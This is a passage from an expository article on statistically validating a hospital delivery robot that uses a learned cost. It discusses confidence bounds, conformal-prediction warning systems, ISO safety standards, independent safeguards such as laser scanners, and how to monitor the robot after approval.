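Suppose the corridor robot has an average cost of 4.2 with a standard deviation of 6, and the limit is 5. With 400 test deliveries, the 95% upper bound is 4.7, and the robot passes. With 100 deliveries, the same average and standard deviation give a bound of 5.2, and it fails. It fails because the evidence is weaker, not because the robot is more dangerous.

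The formula assumes the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when disasters are rare. Suppose a policy has no unsafe steps in 96% of deliveries and 200 in each of the other 4%. Its average is 8, so it should fail. But 50 test deliveries have a 13% chance of containing no disaster, in which case $\bar C$, $s$ and $U$ are all zero and the policy passes. The chance of wrongly approving it is therefore 13% instead of the intended 5%.

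Chittepu and colleagues mention an alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution but requires costs to have a known minimum and maximum. A 600-step delivery can contain from 0 to 600 unsafe steps. With 400 deliveries, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 37 steps to the average, which is too many to test a limit of 5. Adding only one step would require about 540,000 deliveries.

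In their main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model and found no unsafe models in 30 trials. By the formula for trials with no failures, the failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the claimed 10% limit.

A more serious problem with copying this test for a robot is that Chittepu and colleagues score the test answers with the learned cost. A pass therefore shows that the average learned cost is probably low, not that people would find the answers acceptable. They also train the cost model only on comparisons, which cannot determine where zero lies, yet they use zero as the limit. A hospital should have people score the test deliveries instead. Because unsafe steps are hard to count by eye, the hospital may have to settle for acceptable/unacceptable labels and a bound on the violation rate.

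The guarantee also assumes that the prompts people send after release resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. For the robot, new furniture or a busier ward could also make conditions differ from those in the test.

### Warnings with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit how often a warning system misses danger. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to states in which a person stopped the robot. Suppose the nurse has stopped 25 deliveries. The engineers measure the distance from each stopping state to its nearest neighbour among the other 24 and sort the 25 distances. To miss at most 20% of future stops, they pick the distance in position

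$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil=\lceil 26\times 0.8\rceil=21 .$$

The system warns whenever the robot comes within that distance of any recorded stopping state. The distance can account for differences in speed and direction as well as position.

The guarantee holds because the next stopping state comes from the same source as the first 25, so it is no more likely than any of them to be unusually isolated. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but the number of stops limits how low a miss rate it can guarantee. With 25 stops, the lowest is 1 in 26. Guaranteeing a 1% miss rate takes at least 99 stops.

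The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms, which depend on how well the distance measure separates safe states from unsafe ones. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by also using recordings of safe states. In one simulation, a quadcopter whose controller had no information about four obstacles crashed in 52% of flights. With a warning system based on 25 crashes and a target miss rate of 20%, it made 50 test flights without a collision. The theory allows up to $0.2\times 52\%$, or about 10%, of flights to become unsafe without warning. In an experiment with 30 flights, Feldman and colleagues also used human feedback to make a physical quadcopter more cautious.

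*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) points out that a conformal guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, while a hospital has only one. If a simpler version of the method, which keeps calibration data separate, were calibrated on 25 stops with a target miss rate of 20%, about 42% of the resulting warning systems would have a true miss rate above 20%.

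Conformal bounds also don't limit how bad the worst cases can be, as *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) notes. If 95% of deliveries have at most 5 unsafe steps, the other 5% could have 6 or 600. The paper instead bounds the whole distribution of a robot's performance.

A new policy needs a new calibration because the robot stops in different places and for different reasons. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an offset to the old policy's threshold to get one for the new policy, but this requires a bound on how much changing the policy can raise a run's score. Without that bound, the hospital has to collect new stops after every software update that changes how the robot drives.

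### What safety standards require

The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The new edition includes rules from a separate document for robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on contact force and pressure. A hospital delivery robot would come under other standards, but ISO 10218 shows how strict physical safety requirements are.

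A related standard, ISO 13849, grades safety functions by their average rate of dangerous failures. A safety function is a part of the control system that protects people, such as a scanner that stops the robot when someone is too close. The grades run from a, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, to e, which allows fewer than one in 10 million hours. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required grade d, which allows fewer than one in a million hours.

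The benchmarks work on a very different scale. Low and colleagues allow just under 25 units of cost per run. At ten steps per second, a run of 1,000 steps lasts 100 seconds, so a robot that took 25 unsafe steps per run would take 900 an hour. The corridor robot's limit of 5 unsafe steps per one-minute delivery allows 300 an hour.

These figures are for different things. An unsafe step may only mean that the robot passed someone too fast, while a dangerous failure means that a protective function has stopped working. But even if only one unsafe step in 10,000 injured someone, 300 unsafe steps an hour would cause an injury about every 33 hours.

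Trial deliveries can't close a gap this large. The hospital's 300 deliveries without a violation took five hours, which shows with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 0.6 per hour. To show a rate below one per million hours with the same confidence, the robot would have to run for 3 million hours, or about 340 years, without a violation. Engineers meet these requirements by building safety functions from components with known failure rates and adding duplicates and automatic fault checks, but no comparable failure rate is available for a learned cost.

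### Protection that does not depend on the learned cost

The robot therefore needs protection that works even when the learned cost is wrong. A laser scanner can cut power to the wheels when something enters the robot's stopping distance, whatever the policy has chosen. If the policy drives dangerously towards someone once every 100 hours, and the scanner fails to stop the robot in one of every 10,000 such cases, a dangerous approach goes unstopped once every million hours.

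That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the robot's camera and scanner both miss a foot close to the floor, the policy and the scanner will fail together. A safety filter that uses the same learned cost as the policy has the same weakness, because neither will catch a danger that the cost misses.

Limits on speed and contact force reduce the harm when other safeguards fail. Halving the robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy by three quarters. An emergency stop lets people respond to unanticipated dangers, but someone has to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes one second, a robot moving at one metre per second travels a metre before it starts to brake.

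The hospital should record how often these protections activate during the approval test. If the robot makes 300 deliveries and hits no one, but the scanner stops it 40 times, the complete system worked, but the learned constraint often failed to keep the robot at a safe distance.

### Monitoring the robot after approval

Conditions will change after the test, so the robot also needs to detect unfamiliar situations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates its monitor on successful runs, which limits false alarms but not missed failures. The hospital could score how unfamiliar each moment is, for example by how much several networks disagree, and record the highest score in each of 99 successful deliveries. If the alarm sounds only above the 95th-lowest of these scores, at most 5% of later successful deliveries should trigger a false alarm, on average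 over possible calibration sets.

At 40 deliveries a day, this means about two false alarms a day, or 14 a week. If false alarms rise to 50 a week after the hospital rearranges a ward, the deliveries no longer resemble those used for calibration. The robot should then drive more slowly or work under supervision until people have labelled enough new deliveries to repeat the test.

An alarm for unfamiliar situations can't detect a danger that the robot meets every day and the learned cost has always missed. The hospital should also have people label a random sample of ordinary deliveries, including those that triggered no alarm. At 20 a week, it would have 300 new labels after 15 weeks, enough to check whether the violation rate is still below about 1%.
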